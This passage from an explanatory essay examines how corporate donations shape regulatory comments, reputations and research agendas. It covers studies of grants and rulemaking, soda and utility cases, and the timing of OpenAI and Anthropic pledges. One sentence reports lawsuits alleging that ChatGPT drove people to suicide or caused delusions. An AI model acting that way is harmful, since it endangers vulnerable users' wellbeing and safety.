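where "recent" means in the same year or the year before. In an average year, 0.175% of pairs commented on the same rule. How much a grant seemed to add depended heavily on the controls.

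| What the comparison controls for | Added chance after a recent grant (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 |
| The year, the company and the nonprofit | 0.727 |
| The year and each company–nonprofit pair | 0.133 |
| Each pair, plus yearly changes in each company's and each nonprofit's activity | 0.080 |

Comparing each donor-grantee pair only with itself in other years controls for permanent shared interests. Drug companies fund health charities, for example, and both would often comment on the same health rules even if the money had no effect. This control removes almost nine-tenths of the raw association, so most of the overlap between donors and grantees comes from companies funding groups in their own field.

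The remaining 0.133 points, divided by the average of 0.175%, gives the study's best-known result, that a recent grant goes with a 76% increase in the chance of commenting on the same rule. With the strictest controls, the increase is 46%. (News reports on a 2018 draft gave a two- to fourfold increase, which the published article does not support.)

The 76% increase is measured against the average rate for all possible pairs, nearly all of which never exchange any money. *Hall of Mirrors*, Fisman's short summary of the research, describes it as an increase relative to years when the same company and nonprofit had no financial tie. The estimate does compare those years, but the percentage doesn't use their rate as its base. Among pairs with a recent grant, the two comment together in about 1.3% of years, so the increase is nearer to 11% of their own usual rate. But the estimate relies on pairs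 that have a grant in some years and not in others, and their usual rate may be lower than 1.3%, so the most meaningful percentage probably lies between 11 and 76.

The timing is more persuasive than the size. Grants from the year before a joint comment predicted it strongly, and grants from the same year predicted it only weakly. With the strictest controls, grants from the year after did not predict it at all. If companies and nonprofits were just becoming interested in the same subjects, later grants should have been associated with joint comments about as often as earlier ones. The researchers also tracked pairs for five years before and after a first grant, excluding pairs with a second grant soon afterwards, and found that joint commenting rose sharply after the first grant.

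### Similar words

Two organisations can comment on the same rule and disagree about it, so the second test compared what they wrote. The researchers combined everything an organisation had submitted on a rule in a given year and counted the words, giving more weight to words that few other comments contain. They then used latent semantic analysis, a technique that condenses these counts into a shorter list of numbers, called a vector, by grouping words that tend to occur together, such as "mortgage" and "lender". The similarity of two comments with vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

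similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if the comments have nothing in common. The method doesn't account for word order, so "the costs exceed the benefits" and "the benefits exceed the costs" produce the same vector.

After a recent grant, the donor's and grantee's comments were more similar by 4.7% of a standard deviation, with controls for the rule, the company and the nonprofit. When the researchers compared each pair only with itself, the figure was 6.1%. They also tried to hold the subject constant by comparing comments to the same agency from the same industry and the same type of nonprofit, which gave 3.2%. Subtracting each organisation's average vector, to account for its usual writing style, raised all three estimates slightly.

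These effects are small. A shift of 6.1% of a standard deviation would move a pair from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. The two more demanding estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level. The estimates for grants made after the comments were smaller, and none was significant on its own, but in analyses that included both earlier and later grants, neither was generally significant.

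Because similar words can carry opposite messages, the researchers also measured tone, using a list of negative words that finance scholars compiled for company filings. Grants had no detectable effect on how closely the donor's tone matched the grantee's. Bertrand and colleagues reasonably conclude that grantees were not systematically using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them. The test also gives no sign that grants brought the two sides closer together.

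One of the researchers' examples shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a pair of comments. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that works for affordable housing and credit in minority communities. The next year both objected to a draft rule that would have made lenders keep 5% of the risk on many mortgages. They argued that the conditions for exempting a loan, which included a large down payment, would shut out borrowers. That argument suited the bank, but a group that wants poor families to own homes would have good reason to make it anyway. The institute's chief executive, Debra Gore-Mann, told Chicago Booth that funding had never influenced its advocacy and that a bank's agreement with its recommendations was evidence of the institute's success. The researchers do not allege deception in this case.

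### The agency's reply

The third test used the discussion that agencies publish with a final rule. The rule itself is often unsuitable for comparison, since an important change may be a single word. The discussion is longer and goes through commenters' arguments.

Wells Fargo, for instance, complained that a draft of the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' speculative trading, would require checks on every transaction. The agency discussed that objection, which other commenters had also raised, and explained how it had changed the wording in response. The Black Economic Council, a recent Wells Fargo grantee, had separately told the agency that the rule was too complex.

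When a company and one of its recent grantees both commented on a rule, the agency's discussion was closer to the company's comment by about 16% of a standard deviation. This estimate comes from 4,675 company-rule pairs and compares companies that commented on the same rule, adjusting for how closely agencies usually track each company. At agencies that regularly cite commenters by name, companies whose recent grantees also commented received 33% more citations and were more than twice as likely to be cited at all. Across all agencies, the effects on citations were much smaller and in some cases not significant.

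Companies that lobby an agency more might both give more grants and get more of its attention, but the results did not change after controlling for what each company spent on lobbying the agency. A harder problem is that companies care about some rules far more than others. On the rules that matter most to it, a company probably writes a longer and better comment, sends its executives to meetings and alerts its allies. The agency might have paid the company just as much attention if its allies had said nothing. The lobbying records cannot rule out this possibility because they list the agency lobbied but not the rule.

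An agency may also discuss an argument at length in order to reject it. Fisman writes that the content of regulations moves towards the donor's comments, a stronger claim than the test supports. The article more cautiously concludes that, at the least, the company gets more of the regulator's attention.

The first test's pattern was stronger for rules that drew many comments and in industries dominated by a few firms, where each firm gains more from a favourable rule. Research and policy groups commented more than other nonprofits, but grants seemed to affect their commenting less, though this difference was marginally significant at best. If real, the difference would be good news for the advocacy groups and think tanks that AI companies now fund, but the data end in 2016, before most of that funding began.

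### Bought comments or better-funded allies

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for these patterns. In the first, which they call "comments for sale", a nonprofit changes what it tells regulators in exchange for money. In the second, the nonprofit says what it believes, and the grant pays for the staff time needed to read a long draft rule and write a technical reply. Many charities would otherwise stay silent because of the expense. The second explanation is a case of selection, since the company decides only which nonprofits can afford to comment.

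Long-standing agreement between donors and grantees can't fully explain why they comment on the same regulations, because the same pair does so more often just after a grant than at other times. This partly answers the usual defence of corporate giving, which is that companies naturally fund groups that already agree with them, so agreement is no evidence of pressure.

But a company usually knows months ahead that a rule is coming, and it may choose that moment to fund an ally on that subject. A nonprofit that already plans to comment may also ask the company for funding. In either case, a grant would be followed by a joint comment, just as it would if the company had bought the nonprofit's position. Only the similarity test, the weakest of the three, bears on whether grantees changed what they said. Overall, the evidence is fairly strong that companies time some grants around regulation,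 but much weaker that the grants change anyone's position.

Internal documents can sometimes show why a company funds a grantee. In 1993 the Mobil Foundation, an oil company's charity, listed the "Benefits to Mobil" of most grants it planned for the following year. It proposed $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda because a scientist's findings there were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities" and could influence regulation. Mobil evidently chose this scientist for results he already had. Grants with a similar regulatory rationale made up about a tenth of the foundation's budget.

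Electricity companies provide better evidence that donations buy support. Florida Power and Light gave $225,000 to the Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The company doubled its donations in 2014, while it was lobbying the state to weaken energy-efficiency goals. That year the conference filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material, and the state commission cited them when it cut the goals by 90%. The conference's director later said that it had to support the utilities "if we wanted the money". In Ohio, a Cleveland church leader first voiced concerns about a plan by the utility FirstEnergy, and members of the congregation marched against it. The church then received $100,000 from the company's foundation in 2016, and the same leader was the lead signatory of a letter supporting the plan.

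Journalists and campaigners found these cases by looking for abuses, so the cases don't show how often companies buy a grantee's support. Fisman argues that when outsiders see how companies allocate charity, they more often find deliberate attempts to change positions. That is true of the cases he cites, but honest grants to like-minded charities seldom lead to leaks.

Some grantees comment on regulatory matters that seem unrelated to their work. When AT&T sought permission to buy T-Mobile in 2011, in a merger that ultimately failed, its supporters included a Louisiana homeless shelter that had received $50,000 from AT&T five months before it commented. According to the Washington Post's *Some corporations use charitable donations to tilt regulations* (2019), the shelter's director said the money was "in no way connected" with its support, and AT&T denied any exchange. The shelter is unlikely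 to have already held a strong view on phone mergers and only needed funding to express it, but it may have supported a generous donor out of gratitude, without anyone asking for a favour.

### The regulator's mistake

A regulator can be misled even if every grantee is sincere. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the article, showed this with a model in which a grant only eases the nonprofit's budget. The regulator treats a group's decision to comment as evidence of how many people share its view. A company that pays only its allies to comment changes which groups take part, and a regulator who doesn't know about the payments misjudges how widely their views are shared.

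A simple calculation, separate from the paper's model, gives an idea of the size of the error. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a draft rule would or would not raise prices. A company says it would. An apparently independent nonprofit says the same, and each of them is right 70% of the time. If their judgements really are independent, the probability that they are right is

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84%.

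If the nonprofit only repeats the company's view, its comment adds no information, and the regulator should remain 70% confident. A regulator who doesn't know about the repetition expects to be wrong 16% of the time but is wrong 30% of the time.

Now make the nonprofits honest. Let there be five of them, each with its own judgement that is right 70% of the time, and none able to comment without a grant. The company looks for one that agrees with it and pays for that one to write. If the company is right, it will almost certainly find an ally (the chance is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%). If it is wrong, it will still find one with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The regulator, who hears only the company and its ally, should therefore put the probability at

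(0.7 × 0.998) / (0.7 × 0.998 + 0.3 × 0.832) ≈ 74%.

The agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. When the company can choose from ten nonprofits, the figure falls to 71%, barely higher than with the company's word alone.

Regulators can't solve the problem by being suspicious of all nonprofits. A regulator who knows that half of them echo a donor, but not which half, should have about 75% confidence in any agreement. That is too much for the groups that echo a donor and too little for the independent ones, which lose credibility because other groups took grants. This is the main argument for requiring commenters to name their donors. Some donors understand the value of staying out of sight. In a 2010 email about funding outside advocates, an executive at the agricultural company Monsanto wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto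 in the background".

### Soda companies and health groups

From the 2000s, American cities and states considered taxes and other limits on sugary drinks, and the drinks companies had a large stake in what health and community groups said about these measures. In a 2017 study cited by Bertrand and colleagues, Daniel Aaron and Michael Siegel counted about 95 national health organisations that took money from Coca-Cola or PepsiCo between 2011 and 2015. They did not test whether the money affected what the organisations said publicly.

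Save the Children had campaigned for soda taxes in Mississippi, New Mexico, Washington state, Philadelphia and the District of Columbia. It received more than $5 million from the two companies in 2009 and dropped the campaign in 2010. The charity denied at the time that the money had affected its decision. The sincere reading fits this case badly, because extra money should have helped a charity that believed in soda taxes keep campaigning for them. But the dates alone can't rule out that the charity decided tax campaigns were a distraction from its work with children.

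The national association of children's dentists also changed its position after the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million with no formal conditions. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. After the gift, it described the scientific evidence as "unclear".

New York City's mayor tried to ban the sale of large sugary drinks. The local NAACP chapter and the Hispanic Federation, which had both received money from the drinks companies, told a court that the ban would harm minorities most. The judge cited their briefs when he struck down the ban in 2013, but it is unclear how much they influenced his decision.

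Christopher Marquis, a management scholar at Cambridge, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that regulators probably thought such groups were impartial. Philadelphia passed a soda tax in 2016, six years after Save the Children had stopped asking for one, so the magazine's claim that campaigns against soda "fizzled" once the grantees spoke out is too sweeping.

The clearest evidence that a donor shaped a grantee's message concerns the Global Energy Balance Network, an anti-obesity group led by a professor at the University of Colorado. Emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that around the time Coca-Cola gave the group $1.5 million, the company's chief health and science officer edited the group's mission statement, suggested content for its website and advised on who should lead it. The group mostly blamed obesity on too little exercise. It closed after the emails became public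 in 2015.

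## Giving to protect a company's reputation

A company may gain from supporting a food bank or a youth orchestra, even though neither will probably ever comment on a draft regulation. People who hear about the gift may think better of the company and judge its later conduct more kindly, even in matters unrelated to the gift. Psychologists call this a halo effect.

Some companies have planned for this benefit. Climate Investigations Center's *DeSmog Investigation* describes internal documents from Shell, BP, Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute that members of Congress released in April 2024. The documents discuss what the companies hoped to gain from sponsorships, which in the oil industry have gone to art museums, theatres and the Girl Scouts. The documents are good evidence of motive, but not of whether the sponsorships worked.

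Researchers often compare this kind of giving to insurance. The company builds goodwill by giving in good years and relies on it when something goes wrong. If the comparison holds, companies that expect trouble have the most reason to give.

### Smaller fines for well-regarded companies

Prosecutors are useful to study because, unlike customers, they don't buy anything from the companies they judge. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) examined 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. Penalties averaged $22 million. Official guidelines tie the penalty to the revenue the bribes brought in, but prosecutors and companies bargain over the final amount, and nearly every case ends in a settlement.

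In the paper's model, the government and the company settle halfway between what the government expects to collect if talks fail (after its legal costs) and what the company expects to lose. Suppose those amounts are $20 million and $30 million, so the settlement is $25 million. If a jury would probably take $5 million off for a company it liked, both amounts fall by $5 million and the settlement falls to $20 million. A good reputation can therefore save a company money even if the case never reaches a jury. Prosecutors may also give a well-regarded company the benefit of the doubt.

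The researchers measured reputation with a commercial rating that adds up good and bad marks on about 60 indicators, including pollution, staff relations and charity. They compared each company with others in its industry in the same year. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a penalty about 30% lower for the same revenue from bribery, a reduction of $6.6 million from the average penalty.

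Highly rated companies may have committed milder bribery in ways the case files don't record. To address this, the study used the length of each state's legal code, adjusted for population. Companies based in states with more law tend to have better ratings, and a state's laws should have little effect on how badly a foreign subsidiary behaves. With this method, the estimated discount rose to 65%, or $14.3 million. However, the 65% comes from treating a change in a logarithm as a percentage, which overstates large reductions. The coefficient of −0.65 actually implies a discount of 1 − e^(−0.65), or about 48%, roughly $10.5 million.

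The size of the discount depends heavily on the method. The first version of the research, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), put it at only $2 million. Long legal codes might also encourage companies to build better compliance departments, and prosecutors openly give credit for those. Still, the study is decent evidence that a good reputation brings leniency. It is much weaker evidence about gifts, because consistently giving away more than 1.5% of pre-tax earnings gets a company just one good mark, and the study can't separate the effect of that mark from the effect of the others.

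Companies also try to influence jurors directly. In *Buying the Verdict*, Lauren Cohen and Umit Gurun found that companies facing trial raised their advertising in the area by 23% after the suit began and aimed it at the people most likely to serve on the jury. The extra advertising was associated with a higher chance of winning. This looks more like buying goodwill, though through advertising rather than donations.

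### Giving before and after trouble

Companies don't choose when they suffer a data breach, so breaches help show whether trouble leads to giving. *Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) compared companies that had disclosed a breach with unaffected ones. Over the next four years, the breached companies gave $700,000 to $1.49 million more to charity each year and were up to 28 percentage points more likely to have a foundation. Their political action committees gave $100,000 to $250,000 more in the following election cycle.

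The companies seem to have considered whom they needed to win back, since they raised wages after leaks of employee records but not customer records. Charitable giving also rose by $980,000 to $1.85 million a year after a broader set of 2,700 damaging events.

All of these gifts followed trouble, and it is unclear whether they earned the companies any forgiveness. Investors valued the affected companies less, relative to their assets, for up to five years. The valuations might have been even lower without the gifts, but the study has no comparison group of breached companies that gave nothing for some unrelated reason.

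US oil companies must report their spills and their foundations must report their grants, so researchers can study giving that comes before a spill. Luo, Kaul and Seo (2018), in *Winning us with trifles*, compared these records and found that donations worked somewhat like insurance, because the stock market reacted less harshly to spills by generous companies. But the companies that gave more also spilled more. Each $100,000 of donations was associated with $160,000 to $1.9 million of spill damage the next year, according to Carlson School of Management's *Carlson Faculty Show The Dark Side of Corporate Philanthropy Reputation Insurance*.

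Companies that expect accidents may give more in advance (adverse selection, in insurance terms), or companies that feel protected by their reputation may become careless (moral hazard). The study's results fit both explanations. Company growth, which could increase both donations and spills, explains the results less well, because the link appeared only for spills within the company's control and only in states where companies face weaker scrutiny.

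Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing that donations bought goodwill. But it measured only how investors reacted. They may have been guessing that regulators and customers would be lenient, and the study did not test whether that was true.

A company with a bad reputation can also lose political access. McDonnell and Timothy Werner found that after activists called a boycott, politicians refunded a larger share of the company's campaign contributions, Congress invited it to appear less often, and the government awarded it fewer contracts. Brooks recounts in *Q&A*, for instance, that politicians stopped cashing BP's campaign cheques when it faced boycotts after an oil rig fire. Companies therefore have a reason to protect their reputations, since they can lose access they have already paid for. But the boycott study measured the harm from a bad reputation and did not test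 whether charity repairs one.

Giving is sometimes a reliable sign of honesty. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2011) studied eBay sellers who offered matched listings with and without a donation to charity. Buyers preferred the charity listings, mainly when the seller was new and had little track record. The sellers who gave most also drew fewer complaints, so buyers were right to trust them. The oil companies showed the opposite pattern. This may be because an eBay buyer quickly finds out whether the seller was honest and can tell everyone else, while few people can check how well a company maintains its pipelines. AI companies are probably closer to the oil companies, since outsiders see little of how they train and test their models.

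Giving can also backfire. The University of Delaware's *How Faking Social Responsibility May Get Companies Hacked* describes research by John D'Arcy suggesting that some hackers target companies they think are only pretending to be responsible.

### OpenAI and the attorneys general

The largest AI gifts are too recent for studies like these, but their dates are public. The table lists the main announcements, each with a decision that was pending at the time.

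| Date | Announcement | Pending at the time | Purpose the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI convenes a commission on its nonprofit | Review of its restructuring by the attorneys general of California and Delaware | Advice on how to organise its giving |
| July 2025 | OpenAI promises $50 million in grants | The same review | Acting on the commission's advice |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's foundation commits $25 billion, with no timetable | The review had just ended | Health research and protection against harm from AI |
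| March 2026 | The foundation pledges $1 billion within a year | Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit, then heading for trial | Health research, and AI's effects on jobs and mental health |
| October 2026 | Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a fund | Stock market listing, planned for November | Larger and more flexible giving, for example to displaced workers |

Attorneys general supervise charities, and these two could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the company convened the commission while still negotiating with regulators and investors over how much control the nonprofit would have over the business. The commission, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, could only advise. It recommended that OpenAI give the nonprofit far more money and consult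 communities about how AI was affecting them.

OpenAI promised the $50 million in July and took applications from early September to early October. More than 3,000 nonprofits applied, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The attorneys general reached their agreement with the company at the end of October, and the foundation announced the first grants in December. Thousands of community groups were therefore hoping for money from OpenAI in the last weeks of the review, which gave them a reason to avoid criticising it, though nothing in these reports suggests that any of them held back.

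This is hard to classify as image-building, because the attorneys general had to consider charitable work as part of their review. They were deciding whether a charity's assets would still serve its purpose, and the nonprofit had been giving away very little, so a plan to give more addressed a legitimate concern. The $50 million was also a small commitment, about 0.04% of the $130 billion at which OpenAI then valued the nonprofit's stake.

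The outcome gives little sign that the regulators were lenient with the company in return. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business but dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general. The final agreement left the nonprofit's board in charge. Critics wanted stricter terms, and nobody outside the two offices knows whether the company would have faced them without the commission and the grants. Letters or memos from the review could help settle this if they mention the promised money.

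OpenAI's ambitions for the nonprofit also predate the commission. In December 2024 the company said that its restructuring would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history, with programmes in health, education and science. But that statement was part of OpenAI's case for the restructuring, so it doesn't show what the company would have given if it hadn't needed anyone's approval.

OpenAI still faced pressure after October 2025, though of a different kind. On 1 December its for-profit arm offered $2 million for research on AI and mental health. The company was then facing several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or caused delusions. After such allegations, a company would probably want this research whether it was acting responsibly or worried about its image.

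### Anthropic and the stock market listing

Anthropic announced its fund eight days before it published its filing for the listing and about a month before its shares began trading. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, placed the announcement in the context of increasingly negative public reactions to AI. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, called both the fund and Musk's promise of a SpaceX share for every American child "a form of reputation management". Pillai argues that AI companies expect people to blame them for lost jobs and for the resources that data centres use. That may be right, but Pillai infers the motive from the companies' situation and cites no evidence of what they discussed.

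Anthropic also had a practical reason to announce the fund when it did. Slashdot's *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares* (2026) quotes a CNBC passage in which Lise Buyer, who advises companies on stock market listings, said the timing was both mandatory for the offering and "beneficial from an image perspective". Investors need to know before they buy that a company is setting aside 5% of its shares. Anthropic could have set up the fund a year earlier, but to have it in place before the listing, it had to announce it by about then.

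Some of Anthropic's other commitments are older. Amodei made the founders' 80% pledge public in January 2026, although newspapers had begun reporting on a possible listing the month before. The staff matching programme must have existed for some time, since it has separate terms for longer-serving employees. Pollard reports that at an event in April 2025, the co-founder Jared Kaplan recalled that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they had discussed which charities could do the most good. This history makes it less likely that the company invented its interest in giving for the listing, but it doesn't explain why the company added the fund when it did.

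Anthropic also promised $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits in the month of the listing. Canelakes reports that the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and one other local cause. None of these groups is likely to have a view on AI regulation, so anything the company gains from them will be local goodwill.

A pledge brings good publicity long before the donors give the money. The founders can revoke their pledge, and they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until late 2027 unless the restrictions end early. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test of the company's public purpose will come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". She was talking about the whole company, but the same applies to its giving.

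### How much the dates can prove

The digital recording company TiVo once bought a steer for $10,000 and donated it straight back. Two weeks later a local jury awarded TiVo $74 million in a patent case, according to FindLaw. TiVo's lawyer said the steer had nothing to do with the verdict. The dates are suspicious, but we can't tell from them whether any juror knew about the steer, or whether TiVo would have won anyway.

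The timing of a gift is even weaker evidence of its motive when the company always has something at stake. Microsoft announced its Elevate programme a week after saying that it would cut about 9,000 jobs, and a critic could find a similar coincidence for most large gifts. Suppose a company that gives for its image announces 95% of its gifts while an important decision is pending, and a company that doesn't care about its image announces 70% of its gifts at such times. If the two kinds of company seemed equally likely at first, one such announcement would raise the probability that the company gives for its image from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%.

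A company's giving after the decision is more informative. A company that gave only to get through a review should cut back once the review is over. OpenAI's foundation instead paid out most of the promised $50 million and then pledged far more. This counts somewhat against that explanation, although new lawsuits had given it further reasons to seek goodwill. Anthropic may face a clearer test, because its board would decide whether to enlarge the company's fund after the listing. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline for doing so is the offering price of $83, so the board could first add shares when the price reaches about $124.50.

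None of the studies above measured whether gifts change people's opinion of an AI company. The growing hostility to AI doesn't show that the gifts have failed, because it might have grown faster without them. To test whether gifts have an effect, researchers could describe the same harmful incident to all participants, tell a random half about the company's donations, and ask both groups what penalty the company deserves. They could then repeat the experiment with a pledge instead of a completed gift to find out how much credit a company gets for money it hasn't yet given.

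## How a sponsor changes what gets researched

Officials, judges and journalists often rely on research when they assess a company, so a company can gain by funding research long before any dispute begins. By choosing which research to fund, it can skew a whole field even if every scientist in it stays honest. The usual worry is that scientists who take the money will slant their findings, but most sponsored scientists deny this, and many are probably right.

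### Heart drugs and the choice of method

An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, comes before most heart attacks. By the late 1970s doctors had drugs that suppressed arrhythmias, and many expected these drugs to prevent heart attacks too. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) traces how this expectation became medical consensus.

Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that antiarrhythmic drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse. Lown's group judged the drugs by counting deaths, which took years and cost a lot. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured only whether the arrhythmia stopped, which took days or weeks. Drug companies chose to work with researchers who used the quick test because it made the drugs look good.

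Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies became involved. With their support, like-minded researchers published prolifically, and Morganroth went on to write textbooks, organise conferences and sit on advisory panels of the US drug regulator. Winkle also took industry money at first, but began testing the drugs more strictly after noticing possible deadly side effects. The companies then cancelled Winkle's contracts. During the 1980s the quick test became standard, even among researchers with no industry funding.

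In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Even the lowest estimates put the number of people killed by the drugs in the tens of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial, which suggests that they had not sold their judgement.

### The model of industrial selection

Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. The money might have influenced the cardiologists unconsciously, so the two philosophers built a simulation in which that can't happen.

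Twenty simulated researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without treatment and 45% with the drug, so the drug is harmful. In each round, every researcher tries whichever option seems better, sees how often it succeeds, and revises their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They also learn from the results of colleagues they are in contact with.

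The researchers use different methods. One might count a stopped arrhythmia as a success, while another counts only survival. The simulation represents these differences by giving each researcher their own success rate for each option, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate. Someone with a lenient method might see the drug succeed 52% of the time and honestly conclude that it helps.

They also differ in output, starting at between 50 and 100 trials a round. Each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, and productive researchers attract more pupils:

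chance of copying researcher *k* = *k*'s trials / all existing researchers' trials.

The company then funds any researcher whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is, and the money pays for extra trials. Suppose 19 researchers remain after one leaves, and each runs 75 trials, so each has a 5.3% chance of training the newcomer. If the company pays one of them to run 100 more, that researcher's chance rises to 11.5% and everyone else's falls to 4.9%. The funded researcher also supplies more of the data that colleagues learn from.

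Over many rounds, the lenient methods spread and the group became less likely to settle on the better option, and larger grants made this worse. When all the researchers used the same method, the money had no effect because the company had no researcher to favour over the others. A wide range of methods sometimes led the group to the wrong answer even without a sponsor, and the sponsor made this more common.

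Adding a public agency that funded the most productive researchers didn't improve accuracy. The agency counted company-funded trials when it measured productivity, so it gave even more money to the researchers the company already favoured. Accuracy improved when the agency ignored sponsored work, which matters for the design of independent funding bodies.

The simulation shows that a field can go wrong in this way even if it consists entirely of what Holman and Bruner call "epistemic angels". It doesn't show how often real fields do. It also leaves out one way fields correct themselves, because the simulated researchers never examine each other's methods. Real cardiologists took a decade to do so.

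### From methods to topics

In the heart-drug case, selection among research methods shifted a whole field's results in the sponsors' favour, which is a funding effect. The same process can produce an agenda effect when it selects among topics, because it changes what the field studies.

Take 100 research groups, half studying treatments for a disease and half studying its environmental causes. A drug company funds work on treatments. Sponsored groups hire more people, who later start groups of their own, so the treatment side grows by 20% a round and the other side by 5%. After five rounds there are

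50 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 124 groups on treatments and 50 × 1.05⁵ ≈ 64 on environmental causes.

Treatments now have about 66% of the groups, and after ten rounds they would have 79%. If the sponsor left after round five and both sides then grew at the same rate, the split would stay at 66 to 34.

How much of this shift the company caused depends on how much treatment research would have grown without it. If it would have grown by 5% like the rest, the split would have stayed even, and the company's effect on the agenda is 16 percentage points. If other funders would have supported growth of 15% anyway, treatments would have reached 61% without the company, and its effect is only 5 points. Counting groups can't distinguish the two cases, because the count gives 66% in both.

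The effect also depends on whether the field can expand. In the example, environmental research grew from 50 groups to 64, so the sponsor's money didn't necessarily put anyone out of work. If universities had room for only 100 groups in total, the same growth rates would leave 34 on environmental causes, and the sponsored topic would have displaced about a third of the original 50.

### The price of moving a scientist

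The example assumes a topic grows by adding groups, while existing groups keep their current topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) tested how readily scientists change topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a public funder of medical research, lets scientists propose their own projects but also sets money aside for topics its staff choose. Myers used software to score how similar each call for proposals on these topics was to each scientist's earlier papers. Myers then estimated how much this similarity and the money on offer each affected who applied, allowing for the number of rivals a scientist would expect to face.

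*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists needed about four times the expected grant money to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work.

A one-standard-deviation change in research topic is small. In an appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The fourfold rise in funding would get this scientist to work next on something like a vaccine against an HIV-like monkey virus instead of a dengue vaccine. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price at an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting grant of about $333,000.

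At these prices, $100 million a year would pay for about 300 scientists to continue their current work, or for 75 to move one small step away from it. A company that wants more research on a topic will therefore usually do better to find people who already work on it, as the drug companies did. For the same reason, sponsors are more likely to change what gets researched by selecting such people than by getting large numbers of scientists to switch topics.

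Doctoral students have no past work to abandon, so a sponsor can probably steer them much more cheaply, though Myers didn't study them. Steering researchers may also cost less outside biomedicine, because a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Paying scientists to change topics isn't necessarily wasteful, since Myers found that the NIH's targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra expense.

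### The tobacco industry's research committee

Historians can document a deliberate attempt at diversion by tobacco companies because lawsuits in the 1990s made the companies' internal papers public. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) summarises this history, drawing on work by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In 1953 researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. That December the heads of six major US tobacco companies, advised by a public relations firm, agreed to use science to counter such findings. The next year they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, and hired the geneticist C. C. Little to run it.

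The committee's stated purpose was to support research on smoking and health, but it mainly sought out, funded and promoted science that cast doubt on the link with cancer. The companies' own researchers had already found that link.

The tobacco companies' committee supported scientists including Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who studied asbestos. His work was sound and showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Evidence of another cause helped the companies obscure the role of cigarettes. Hueper's findings were true, so there was no funding effect in this work. The agenda effect may also have been modest, because he was already a noted asbestos researcher and might have done much the same research without the committee. The documents are much better evidence of what the companies wanted than of how much they influenced the field.

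The committee also publicised research it had not paid for. In 1954 it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable findings. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing, and they built a simulation to test how well it can work.

In one simulation, scientists compare an old treatment that succeeds half the time with a new one that is slightly better. Policymakers, who start out doubtful about the new treatment, hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who forwards every study that favours the old treatment. The propagandist invents nothing and has no contact with the scientists. In many runs of the simulation, the policymakers become almost certain that the old treatment is better, even as the scientists become almost certain that the new one is.

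The trick depends on chance results. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time. In a study of ten patients, it will do worse than 50% about 26% of the time, so 20 scientists running such studies will produce about five misleading ones a round. With 100 patients per study, the rate falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 to below 0.1%. The policymakers did better when studies were large, when the treatments differed more, and when they listened to more scientists. But they often did worse when there were more scientists they didn't listen to, because the propagandist then had more studies to choose from.

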